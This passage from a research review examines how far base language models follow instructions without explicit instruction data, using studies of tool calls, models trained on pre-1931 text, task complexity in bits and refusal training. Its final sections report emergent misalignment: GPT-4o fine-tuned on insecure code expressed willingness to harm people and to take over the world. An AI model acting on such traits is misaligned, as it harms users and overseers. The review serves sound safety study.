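| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0% | 0.8% | 11.5% |
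| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0% | 19.1% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 25.9% | 14.9% | 58.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 18.9% | 33.8% | 69.8% |

With the chat template, six of the base models failed all 32 attempts at every task, while the two Qwen3.5 models produced valid tool calls. Size doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen3.5-4B succeeded and the much larger Qwen2.5-32B failed. Qwen3.5-4B also did better with its family's template than with the plain-text prompt, as one would expect if it had trained on that format before post-training. But the larger Qwen3.5 model did better with plain text, and the training recipes of these models are not fully public. Deliberately added tool-call data is the most likely explanation, but the test can't confirm it.

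On another tool-use test, all eight base models succeeded with the chat template in some attempts, from 16% to 70%, so the six zeros don't show a general inability to use tools or work with a template. On the first test, the base Gemma-4-31B with the plain-text prompt solved 86.5% of the tasks at least once in 32 attempts, slightly more than the 83.0% its tuned version solved with the chat template.

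This weakens another argument by An and colleagues, that base models can't have trained on a meaningful amount of text in their chat template because they don't answer properly until they are tuned. Gemma-4-31B failed completely in one format and did well in another, so a base model's failure is weak evidence of what it can do. A model could have trained on many instructions in a different format, or on too few to change its default behaviour, and still ramble when it first receives a chat prompt.

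Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) report in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that Qwen3-1.7B-Base cannot parse chat-template tokens, so they used plain prompts. They mention this as a limitation of their comparison and give no failure rate. Huan and colleagues found that the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model did well on IFEval. Its larger size, a different prompt format or different data could explain the difference. A result from one base model may therefore not hold for another, even within a family.

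### Models trained only on old text

Text written before chatbots existed can't contain chat transcripts or instruction datasets. Several groups have trained language models only on such text, usually to study history or to test whether a model can predict later events. These models are also the best available test of whether instruction following needs modern instruction data.

One of the largest is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe how they made it conversational in three steps:

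1. They extracted instruction-response pairs from old reference works, such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, encyclopedias and collections of poems, and fine-tuned the base model on them.
2. They wrote artificial requests for tasks such as summarising a document, had talkie answer them, and trained it to prefer the answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated higher.
3. They fine-tuned it again on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

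The material in the first step resembles a combination of Hewitt and colleagues' recipe and poem datasets, with more kinds of text added. It doesn't seem to have been enough for good instruction following. Claude rated how well talkie's answers followed instructions, and the average rose from 2.0 out of 5 at the start of the second step to 3.4 by the end.

This is weak evidence that a model trained on old text needs more help than a modern one. Levine and colleagues report no rating for the untuned model and did not put a modern model through the same first step. Old text also has the disadvantage that scanning software makes many mistakes when transcribing printed pages. In their experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

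The second and third steps introduced modern habits. After reinforcement learning, an earlier 7-billion-parameter version of talkie answered in "listicles", the numbered articles common on the web. *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent the past, found that the finished 13-billion-parameter model struggled even with fill-in-the-blank questions, although it beat GPT-4o at tasks such as writing passages that might have appeared in a given historical setting.

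TypewriterLM needed less help from modern sources. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained this 7-billion-parameter model on text from 1700 to 1913, almost all of it from books. They then built a historical counterpart to LIMA, also with 1,030 examples. Apart from common function words, each response could contain only words from the old passage it was based on. Claude Opus wrote most of the instructions to fit the responses, and people checked them.

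They also made a much larger set of 287,860 pairs. To avoid having a modern model write its instructions, they trained TypewriterLM itself to write an instruction for any given response.

Luo and colleagues compared the tuned versions with the untuned model by asking each about historical events from before its cutoff. Each question described an event and asked the model to explain it and give the year. A modern model judged whether the answer added correct information to the description, and whether it also gave the right year.

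| Model | Correct information | Correct information and year |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM, untuned | 6.1% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, 1,030 pairs | 20.5% | 3.6% |
| TypewriterLM, 287,860 pairs | 20.3% | 6.2% |
| talkie, untuned | 8.8% | 2.9% |
| talkie, tuned | 53.3% | 34.5% |

Tuning on about a thousand pairs more than tripled the share of questions to which TypewriterLM gave correct information. A set that small can't have taught it much about hundreds of events, so the tuning must mostly have made it better at using what it had learned from old books. A small amount of tuning can therefore improve a model's answers even if pretraining included no chatbot text. The figures for talkie are harder to interpret because its tuning data included encyclopedia entries and conversations with Claude, which could have added knowledge.

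TypewriterLM is still a poor assistant by modern standards. On the 376 AlpacaEval instructions that a model with only historical knowledge could plausibly answer, the version tuned on 1,030 pairs won 46.5% of comparisons with GPT-1900, a model less than half its size that was tuned on answers from modern language models. The version tuned on the larger set won slightly fewer, 42.0%. On IFEval, the version tuned on 1,030 pairs was significantly worse than tuned talkie on all four scores, while the version tuned on the larger set was significantly worse on only one. More pairs may therefore help exact compliance more than general helpfulness.

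Keeping modern text out completely is difficult. Talkie can give some details about the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. TypewriterLM correctly answered questions about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced these answers to periodicals catalogued under their first year of publication. But TypewriterLM was correct about less than 1% of events after its cutoff, so its pretraining data is unlikely to contain a meaningful number of chat transcripts.

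Old text does contain questions with answers, though. Luo and colleagues took some of their training dialogues from parliamentary debates and from catechisms, which teach religious doctrine through questions and answers. Their pretraining data also include court proceedings. Levine and colleagues tuned on cookbooks and letter-writing guides, which pair a title or purpose with a matching text. These models can therefore show what happens without chatbot-era data, but not whether a model could learn to follow instructions from text that never answers a question.

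### An experiment that could settle it

Levine et al. and Luo et al. both tuned their models on pairs of instructions and responses, and neither team reports training on responses alone. Luo et al. have released their base model and training data, so a first test could train that model on their 1,030 examples with the instructions removed. This would also remove the instructions that Claude wrote, although a modern model would still have helped choose the responses.

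A larger experiment could use talkie and its modern twin, which talkie-lm provides for controlled comparisons. The twin has the same architecture and used the same amount of computation, but its developers trained it on recent web text. Researchers would train separate copies of both base models on the full historical pairs, on the responses alone, and on a single task such as writing poems from titles. They would then use the historically answerable AlpacaEval instructions to compare the response-only and single-task copies with the full-pair copy of the same base model.

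If response-tuned talkie won about 40% of the time, as Hewitt and colleagues' models did, instruction following would not depend on chatbot-era data. If it won only a few percent of the time while its twin won 40%, something in modern web text must help. That could be chat transcripts, the web's much larger supply of forum threads, or cleaner text.

Win rates alone could be misleading if both copies of talkie gave poor answers. The judge would have little basis for choosing between them, so the win rate could approach 50% even though neither copy followed instructions. This is a realistic problem because talkie was rated only 2.0 after training on full pairs. People should also rate each answer on its own, including answers from the untuned models.

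For current models, a more useful experiment would be to repeat Olmo 3's mid-training three times, replacing the instructions, the artificial questions or the written-out reasoning with ordinary web text each time, and then response-tune each resulting model. This would take far less compute than repeating all of pretraining, since mid-training covers only 100 billion tokens. Comparing the models would show how much of their instruction following depends on data that the developers added deliberately.

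## How much explicit instruction data is still needed?

A base model needs no instruction data to start following instructions recognisably, but it may still need a lot to follow them well. The evidence for the first claim is that response tuning, most kinds of single-task fine-tuning and the three handwritten rules each raised a base model's win rate above 10%, the level Hewitt and colleagues associate with reasonable responses. They conclude that instructions add something to tuning but are not crucial for baseline instruction following.

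The same experiments are only weak evidence that these models follow instructions well, because they were compared against a weak chatbot and win rates don't measure exact compliance. An and colleagues present response tuning as a way to study pretrained models. They don't recommend it as a practical method, because models trained on full instruction-response pairs do better.

Response tuning also saves little work. It discards LIMA's instructions but keeps about a thousand carefully chosen answers, which people wrote or selected with particular requests in mind. A developer who has such answers usually has the requests too.

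Better evidence comes from studies that vary the amount of tuning data or measure how much information a base model needs to reach a given score.

### Measuring need in bits

Supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis have argued that a base model can adapt to a new task after training on few examples, after a change to few parameters, or with only a good prompt. These adaptations are hard to compare because examples, parameters and prompts are measured in different units. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, compare them by treating each as a computer program and measuring its length in bits.

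In their framework, a task *T* consists of possible inputs and outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs, and a rule that scores each output. A program's score is the average it gets over the inputs. The *task complexity* at a score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches that score:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

If the program may also use a model's weights θ, the definition becomes

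$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The difference between the two lengths is the information the model contains about the task at that score. A program that solves 90% of school maths problems without a model would presumably be very long, because it would have to contain everything needed to understand English and plan a calculation. With a language model, the program might only have to load the model and show it a few solved problems.

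Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate the superficial alignment hypothesis as the claim that, given a pretrained model, a short program is enough for many useful tasks that would otherwise need a long one. They plot the best score they can reach at each program length, without setting a cutoff for a short program or a high score. They build the programs in three ways.

| Kind of program | What it contains | What it does when it runs |
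|---|---|---|
| Data | Compressed training examples | Fine-tunes the model on them, then answers |
| Parameters | A small set of trained parameters, such as LoRA matrices | Adds them to the model, then answers |
| Prompt | Compressed examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task | Places them before each input, then answers |

The compression uses the language model itself. A token that the model gives probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits to store, so a token with a probability of one half takes one bit and a token with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. Text that the model predicts well therefore takes few bits. In the experiments, prompts gave the best scores at the shortest lengths, data at medium lengths and trained parameters at the longest.

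All the results are upper bounds. A one-megabyte program that scores 60% proves that the complexity at 60% is at most one megabyte, but a shorter program might exist, and no general procedure can find the shortest. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tried combining the data and parameter methods, but this gave no improvement. Their estimates may already be close to the true complexity, or this combination may just have been a poor one.

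A program's length also doesn't measure how hard the program is to find. A small set of LoRA matrices adds only its own size to the length, even if training it took tens of thousands of examples. So a task can have low complexity given a model and still require a large dataset in practice.

### How many bits does exact compliance take?

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured instruction following with IFEval, which has no training set, so they built one. They took 15,000 Tülu 3 training prompts with the kinds of rules IFEval tests, had a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model write ten answers to each, and kept the correct ones. Removing duplicates left 37,000 examples.

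The pretrained Olmo3-7B in these experiments is the checkpoint from the end of the first stage of pretraining, before the Allen Institute adds instruction data in mid-training. Its web text may still have contained some chat transcripts.

Measured by program length, adapting this checkpoint took very little information. The best program scored 68.5% on IFEval and was about 2.5 × 10⁷ bits long, or roughly 3 megabytes. The checkpoint's pretraining data came to almost 24 terabytes, nearly eight million times as much.

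On the school maths benchmark GSM8K, Olmo3-7B reached its best score, 67.6%, with about 5 × 10⁶ bits, a fifth of what it needed for its best score on IFEval. With only 4,358 bits, the 32-billion-parameter version solved 72.2% of the problems, while none of the three pretrained models solved more than 29.6% without help. Given its length, the 4,358-bit program was probably a prompting program. The script for one takes 3,704 bits, which would leave only about 80 bytes for the compressed examples.

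These lengths are upper bounds, so the gap between the two tasks may partly reflect how well each search worked. The gap still suggests that a pretrained model needs more new information to follow a set of exact rules than to show mathematical ability it already has.

For the post-trained version of Olmo3-7B, programs longer than about 10⁴ bits, just over a kilobyte, added little. Post-training had already put the necessary information into the weights, but the Olmo 3 models' post-training used 45 billion tokens, including training data for both IFEval and GSM8K. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the effect.

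Adaptation with 37,000 examples could not always replace full post-training. With the best program tried, the pretrained checkpoint of Hugging Face's SmolLM3 reached 49.6% on IFEval, while the post-trained model reached 70.5%.

### What does a low IFEval score mean?

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also ran their methods on an Olmo3-7B with random weights and no pretraining. Its best score on IFEval was 26.6%, compared with 1.1% on school maths.

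They don't explain the 26.6%, but a possible reason is that a text can satisfy some of the test's rules, such as a ban on commas or a requirement to use only lowercase letters, without having anything to do with the request. Even a network with no previous training on English could learn from 37,000 correct answers to produce text that passes such checks fairly often. The same strategy fails in maths because each problem has its own answer.

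IFEval scores in the twenties are therefore poor evidence that a model has understood its instructions. Several narrowly trained models scored in this range, including Qwen3-14B, which scored 22.0% after Cheng and colleagues trained it on maths solutions, and Mistral-7B, which scored 22.0% to 25.3% after Zhang and colleagues trained it on maths, code and logic. Llama-3-8B scored 36.0% after training on article continuations, but even that is less than ten points above the score reached with random weights.

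A low score doesn't show that a model ignores its instructions either, since a helpful answer can still break a rule. The 26.6% isn't a chance level for every study, because the random network was trained specifically for this test and studies count partly correct responses differently.

As a control, researchers could shuffle a model's answers among the prompts and score them again. Answers that still pass after shuffling do not depend on the instruction, so only the difference between the two scores would show that the model had used it.

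### Does more tuning data keep helping?

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, challenged the idea that a small set of examples is enough. They fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models on increasing numbers of examples, from 100 up to 10,000 where the dataset was large enough. The scores kept rising and roughly followed a power law,

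$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

where *P* is the score, *D* is the number of examples, and *a* and *b* depend on the model and the task. Under this formula, ten times as much data always multiplies the score by the same factor, 10 to the power of 1/*b*. The table shows the relative improvement that their fitted values imply for a tenfold increase. For IFEval, they trained on two datasets: Dolly, which contains ordinary requests, and Conifer, whose requests contain many constraints.

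| Test and training data | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, trained on GSM8K | 35% | 59% | 52% |
| IFEval, trained on Conifer | 21% | 28% | 26% |
| IFEval, trained on Dolly | 12% | 16% | 17% |

Additional data improved maths scores more than IFEval scores, but none of the curves had levelled off. The law can't hold indefinitely, since a score can't exceed 100%, and Raghavendra and colleagues found that it fitted instruction-following scores less consistently than maths scores.

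The smaller models were trained for three passes over every dataset, so more examples also meant more updates, from about 150 for 100 examples to 1,875 for 10,000. Some of the gain could come from the extra updates rather than the extra examples. A run with 100 examples and many more passes would have helped to separate the two, although it might also have overfitted.

Raghavendra and colleagues sorted the wrong answers by type of mistake and found that most of the improvement in format came within the first 100 examples, while mistakes in reasoning continued to decline up to the full dataset. A developer who only glanced at the answers after 100 examples might therefore think the model had learned the task.

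They then compared two versions of Llama-3-8B, one tuned on LIMA's thousand examples and the other on a thousand examples of the tested task. GPT-4o judged which version's answers were better.

| Test | Correct: LIMA | Correct: task data | Judge prefers LIMA | Judge prefers task data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Questions that need two facts | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

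On maths, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was right less than a third as often as the other, apparently because it answered in the style of a chatbot. This matters because most of the evidence on implicit instruction tuning consists of win rates. A model with a high win rate against a LIMA-tuned model may still reason poorly, and the maths-trained models in Hewitt and colleagues' experiments may have lost some comparisons because their answers were terse.

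Task data can also teach a model to use facts it receives later. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after Llama-3-8B's training data ends, and described the relevant event in each prompt. The base model correctly answered 34% of the questions that required combining the event with another fact. A LIMA-tuned version answered 48%, and a version trained on 2,700 older questions answered 71%. Part of the gain over the base model again comes from learning to give an answer at all, since the base model got only 49% of the simple questions right even though the prompt contained the answer. But the gap between the two tuned versions is harder to explain by format alone.

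Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that these results contradict only one reading of the hypothesis, that performance should stop improving after a few examples. Their definition includes the target score, so reaching a high score can take little information while reaching a higher one takes much more. Olmo3-32B solved 78.4% of the school maths problems with a 151-kilobyte program, the size of one ImageNet picture. Their largest programs did not do substantially better, so a higher score may take considerably more information.

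The reply reconciles the two sets of results by weakening the hypothesis. Unless someone specifies in advance which score is good enough, slow improvement with more data can never count against the hypothesis. How much data someone should collect depends on the score they need. A few hundred examples may be enough for a model that drafts replies for a person to check, but not for one whose output goes straight into another program.

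### Is the change only in the choice of words?

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, asked a different question: how much of tuning consists of choosing different words for the same underlying content? In its last step, a language model multiplies an internal vector by a matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Chen and colleagues kept the rest of the base model fixed and changed only this output layer:

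$$\text{scores} = (W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W)\, f_{\text{base}}(x)$$

Here *f*_base(*x*) is the vector that the base model computes for the text so far. Training changed only Δ*W*, to make the next-token probabilities match those of the tuned chat model. The earlier layers, which relate words to each other and represent what the text is about, kept their pretrained weights.

| Llama-2 version | 7B: school maths | 7B: TruthfulQA | 13B: school maths | 13B: TruthfulQA |
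|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 34% | 6.6% | 23% |
| Tuned on LIMA | 5.8% | 42% | 11.4% | 51% |
| New output layer only | 14.0% | 66% | 22.6% | 55% |
| Meta's chat version | 23.0% | 68% | 32.4% | 71% |

The new output layer alone eliminated toxic and harmful answers on the two tests that measured them, as full tuning did. It also produced most of the gain on TruthfulQA, but only 53% to 62% of the gain in maths.

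In one example, the base model with the new output layer was asked for the total price of some pastries. It copied the chat model's careful, step-by-step style and calculated each item correctly, but then added 204, 160 and 330 and got 894 instead of 694. The chat model wrote a 6 where the base model would have written an 8. No general preference for certain tokens could fix this, because the right digit depends on the sum.

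The new output layer matched the chat model almost perfectly for roughly the first ten tokens of an answer and less well after that. This fits the finding that fixed openings can greatly change how a base model answers. It also suggests that adapters that change token probabilities without changing how the model processes the request, such as Hewitt and colleagues' three rules, are limited.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that there is no reason to call only this kind of change superficial. They repeated the output-layer method with Olmo3-7B and found that it gave neither short programs nor high scores. An output layer has a row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, so storing a change to all of it takes many bits. Other programs were shorter and solved far more maths problems. On their definition, improving a model's reasoning can therefore be superficial, because it takes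 little added information.

Chen and colleagues use "superficial" to describe where in the model a change happens, while Vergara-Browne and colleagues use it to describe how few bits are needed to specify the change. A small change in an early layer can affect everything the model computes afterwards, so a change can be short to describe and still affect more than word choice. The objection therefore doesn't refute Chen and colleagues' finding that reasoning takes more than a new output layer, but that finding does not show that reasoning takes a large amount of tuning data.

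### What do explicit instructions still add?

Explicit instruction data most clearly helps with exact compliance, especially with unfamiliar constraints. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues argue in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) that models have become good at IFEval's 25 types of constraint without becoming equally good at constraints in general. Their test, IFBench, has 300 prompts and 58 new constraint types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval at the time, but strong models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench.

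Pyatkin and colleagues then trained models specifically on constraints, combining ordinary requests with IFEval's constraints and 29 further types, none of which appear in IFBench. The models wrote their own answers, a program checked them, and reinforcement learning rewarded the ones that complied. Most experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts. The AlpacaEval scores in the table are measured against the benchmark's standard opponent, which is much stronger than the LIMA-tuned copies in Hewitt and colleagues' comparisons.

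| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B after instruction tuning | 72.8% | 20.7% | 12.4% |
| After further training on preferences between answers | 81.1% | 25.5% | 33.5% |
| After constraint training as well | 92.2% | 44.6% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base model after constraint training only | 87.8% | 53.7% | 1.1% |

(The paper's introduction gives IFBench scores about one point higher for the two constraint-trained models.)

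Tülu 3 scored 20.7% on unfamiliar constraints after ordinary instruction tuning and 25.5% after preference training. Further training aimed at compliance raised the score to 44.6%. This training used instructions with an automatic check in place of example answers, whereas response tuning uses answers without instructions. For exact compliance, the instructions seem to be what matters.

The Qwen model complied with constraints better than many full chat models but hardly ever won on general helpfulness, which is almost the reverse of how an implicitly tuned model behaves. Tülu 3 also became less helpful, as measured by AlpacaEval. Pyatkin and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a request for a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. Many models write a good recipe but break the rule, while models trained on constraints tend to obey the rule but write a worse recipe. Pyatkin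 and colleagues suggest adding a reward for general answer quality.

Variety in the constraints mattered as well. Training with up to five or six constraints per request gave better results than training with up to three, although IFEval combines at most three and IFBench at most two. Models trained only on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse when tested on limits of 1 to 20. Training on a wider range than the test's worked as well as training on the same range, and often better. Leaving out all constraints on length or on keywords clearly lowered IFEval scores, but leaving out those on capital letters or on format barely did, so only some kinds of compliance carry over from other training.

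Explicit pairs also help a model choose a suitable format. When An and colleagues asked for common topics in computer science job interviews, Llama-3.1-8B gave a numbered list after instruction tuning and a paragraph after response tuning. Both answers were relevant, but the judge preferred the list. Relevance can come from pretraining, but answering brainstorming requests with lists is a convention that a developer chooses.

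The evidence on conversations with several turns is thinner. Hewitt and colleagues tested their models on single requests, and so did An and colleagues. In a later turn, an instruction can refer to something the model wrote earlier. IFBench includes a version of this, in which the user gets an ordinary answer and then asks for a rewrite that satisfies a constraint. The best indication that multi-turn examples help is Zhao and colleagues' prompting experiment, where adding a second question and answer to each example improved Llama-3.1-8B's replies to follow-up questions. Nobody has compared response tuning on whole conversations with response tuning on single answers.

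### Why the number of examples is a poor measure

Published datasets vary widely in size. LIMA has about a thousand examples. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, reports instruction tuning on 57,940 examples with about 28 million tokens. Olmo 3's post-training data has 45 billion tokens, about 1,600 times as many. But these totals don't show how much data instruction following itself requires, because the datasets serve different goals, and much of the data for a modern model teaches mathematics, code and long reasoning.

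Even for a single goal, the number of examples needed depends on the dataset. According to Raghavendra and colleagues' fitted curves for Llama-3-8B, it would take 10,000 examples from Dolly to reach an IFEval score of about 48%, but fewer than 200 from Conifer. The curves are approximate, so the ratio is not precise, but the difference is too large to ignore.

Conifer's requests are more specific than Dolly's. A typical Dolly request is "How do I start running?", which many different answers would satisfy, and Dolly's answers mostly show the model what a helpful paragraph looks like. A typical Conifer request asks for strategies for cold-calling senior investors and adds eight requirements, including a bulleted list and attention to time zones. Conifer's answers show how the wording of a request changes what the model should write.

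Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh (2026), in *Task-Specificity Score*, propose a way to measure this for each example. Their data consist of an instruction *I*, an input *X* such as a passage of text, and an output *Y*. For every example, a language model writes *K* other instructions that someone might plausibly give for the same input. The score compares how probable the output is under the real instruction and under the alternatives:

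$$\text{TSS} = \log \frac{p(Y \mid I, X)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(Y \mid I_k, X)}$$

Suppose an output has a probability of 0.02 under the real instruction. If its average probability under the alternatives is 0.01, the score is log 2, or about 0.7. This can happen when a short factual sentence works equally well as an answer to a question and as a summary of the passage. If the average is 0.00001, the score is about 7.6, and the instruction almost determines the output. Removing the instruction from the training data would lose little information in the first case and a lot in the second.

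Kadasi and colleagues used a refined version of the score, which also favours fluent outputs, to select and weight training data. In eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, training on part of the dataset gave the best result, though the part was not always chosen by specificity. In the most striking case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 36.8% on four tests when trained on 45% of the data selected using specificity, compared with 35.3% for a random 45% and 34.8% for all of the data.

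Most of the other gains were small, and picking the best of several methods after seeing the scores exaggerates them. The models had at most about a billion parameters, and the tests covered knowledge and common sense, where exact compliance hardly matters. The score may be more useful for predicting what response tuning loses. If it works as intended, removing the instructions should hurt performance more for Conifer than for Dolly, and more on IFEval than on AlpacaEval, but nobody has tried this.

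Bits are also an imperfect unit for measuring instruction data. A recipe's ingredients and quantities take many bits to store but teach a model nothing about following instructions, while a short constraint such as "answer in lowercase" takes few bits and changes every word of the answer. Developers can get a more useful estimate of how much data they need by training on several amounts of each kind and testing relevance, format, exact compliance and conversation separately.

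## What does this mean for the safety of narrowly tuned models?

A developer who tunes a base model to write poems may unknowingly release a general chatbot. Hewitt and colleagues therefore advise developers to test a model adapted to one task as they would test a general-purpose chatbot, including for safety. If a user asks the poem writer how to make a weapon, it may try to answer, and its training data contained no examples of refusing.

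Developers could easily miss this, because they would normally test a poem writer with poem titles, and it responds to those with poems. Of the five narrow datasets, only chess produced a narrow model, though developers may assume that any narrow dataset will. It is hard to predict from a dataset whether the model will be narrow.

The warning is an inference, since Hewitt and colleagues measured how helpful the answers were, not how often the models complied with harmful requests. Their single-task models were also weak and would probably have given poor instructions for anything dangerous, though a larger base model could give better ones.

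The warning matters less to developers who start from a chat model, because they already know it answers all kinds of requests. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fine-tunes only instruction-tuned models, on the grounds that this better represents how developers adapt models.

### Learning to refuse from refusals alone

One precaution is to add refusals to the training data. An and colleagues showed how well this can work by training a model on up to 500 refusals and 1,000 ordinary responses, without the requests. They took the refusals from an existing safety dataset, and each gave a reason, for example that helping with a crime is illegal and wrong. For comparison, they trained a second model on the same responses paired with their requests.

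Both models then received four sets of harmful requests and one set of harmless requests that were worded like harmful ones. A larger Llama model classified each answer as refusal or compliance. An answer that first refused and then gave the information counted as compliance. The classifier was right on 98% of 120 trial answers, half of which were deliberately tricky.

The table shows the results with LIMA's responses. The figures for harmful requests are averages over the four sets.

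| Model | Harmful requests refused: responses only, none added | Responses only, 500 added | Pairs, 500 added | Harmless requests refused: responses only, 500 added | Pairs, 500 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 24% | 72% | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 85% | 77% | 29% | 13% |
| Mistral-7B | 24% | 41% | 69% | 4% | 9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 24% | 35% | 69% | 18% | 14% |

Gemma-2-9B came close to its paired counterpart, with only slightly more false refusals. Llama-3.1-8B refused harmful requests even more often than its paired counterpart, but it also refused harmless ones more than twice as often. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B fell far short of their paired counterparts.

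Refusal rates also depended on which ordinary responses were used. After training on Alpaca's responses and 500 refusals, Gemma-2-9B refused 88% of harmful requests, compared with 92% after paired training. Llama-3.1-8B refused only 62%, compared with 91% after paired training, so its good result with LIMA doesn't hold in general.

Adding more refusals to the training data didn't always help either. Mistral-7B refused 60% of harmful requests after training on LIMA with 100 refusals added, 45% with 200 and 41% with 500. An and colleagues report one figure for each combination, so some of this decline may be due to variation between training runs.

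Refusals made up a third of the training responses in the largest mixture. A model that had learned only how common they were would refuse about a third of all requests, whether harmful or not. Mistral-7B refused 41% of the harmful requests and 4% of the harmless ones, so even this model could partly tell them apart. Training on refusals can teach a model how to refuse, including which reasons to give. But the training data did not link refusals to requests, so the model must have learned when to refuse mostly from pretraining. Training on request-response pairs seems to make models apply that knowledge more reliably.

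An and colleagues found the same pattern without any training. They gave base models a prompt with three ordinary answers and one refusal but no example requests. GPT-4 rated the models' safety about as highly as when the prompt included the requests.

A model that complies with 59% of harmful requests isn't safe to release, even if its refusals show some understanding. Developers who have collected refusals usually have the requests too, so they should train on both.

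### Base models refuse before any tuning

Response-tuned models refused between 18% and 43% of harmful requests, depending on the model and dataset, even when An and colleagues had added no refusals to the training data. The ordinary responses in that data may have included some refusals, but base models also refuse without any tuning.

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. On average, the base models refused 48% of them, while the corresponding chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", so they may have missed refusals that were worded differently.

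They also computed a "refusal direction" by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Adding this direction to the base models' activations raised refusals of harmful requests to over 88%. Removing it from the base versions of Qwen and Gemma almost eliminated their refusals, whether the direction came from the base model or the chat model. In these two families, chat training therefore seems to strengthen a mechanism that already exists in the base model.

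That mechanism may have come from pretraining data. Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe text out of its data, and Qwen's developers are known to have included instruction data in the next generation of their models, as commenters on the post pointed out. Both models could also have trained on ChatGPT refusals from the web.

LLaMA 1 is a better test because its web data predate ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but in short, blunt sentences rather than the long moral explanations its chat version gives. Removing the refusal direction did not stop it from refusing. When the researchers added a direction taken from the base model, it often claimed that it didn't understand the request or couldn't help, which they call an "incompetent refusal". Pythia-12B, another older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests with a plain prompt and often wrote nonsense. It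 refused all of them when the prompt first described a helpful and polite assistant, though some of these were also incompetent refusals.

These results weaken An and colleagues' evidence that models learn when to refuse from the training responses. Both studies used Gemma-2-9B, whose base version already refused many harmful requests. So the 500 refusals may have strengthened an existing tendency, which may come partly from filtered data or chatbot text. This still supports the broader idea that tuning brings out what models learned in pretraining.

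A developer can't rely on these refusals, though. The models failed to refuse about half of the harmful requests, and Kissane and colleagues warn that small changes to the prompt can considerably alter a base model's behaviour. Tuning for helpfulness could also remove the refusals. For example, Hewitt and colleagues' handwritten penalties against needless refusals would presumably suppress justified ones too. Comparing refusal rates before and after single-task fine-tuning would show whether it also reduces refusals.

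### When harmfulness spreads from the training data

Narrow training can make a model too willing to answer, but it can also make its answers to ordinary questions malicious, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws. When asked unrelated questions, the model then expressed a willingness to harm people and a desire to take over the world. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that neither secure code nor insecure code presented as educational had this effect.

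In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o. On Betley and colleagues' eight main questions, 7.5% of its answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 0.2% after training on secure code. Questions about the model's wishes or about ruling the world produced the largest differences, while the one about boredom produced almost none. Betley and colleagues had chosen those eight questions because they gave interesting results. In their own study, the misalignment rate was 20% on the eight questions and 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance.

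Emergent misalignment resembles implicit instruction tuning, since in both cases training on one subject changes how a model responds to others. A model tuned on poems can write a recipe without putting it in verse, an ordinary ability that the poems did not demonstrate. In emergent misalignment, however, a trait of the training data spreads to other subjects, as when a model trained on insecure code gives a malicious answer about its wishes. Under the persona account, this difference would arise because sabotaging a user's code suggests a malicious character, while writing a poem suggests almost nothing about character.

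Harmless-looking data can also cause some broad misalignment in chat models. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from a Stack Exchange archive. The most downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but both caused some. Part of the misalignment may therefore come from fine-tuning itself, which can weaken a chat model's earlier safety training.

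### Does it happen in base models?

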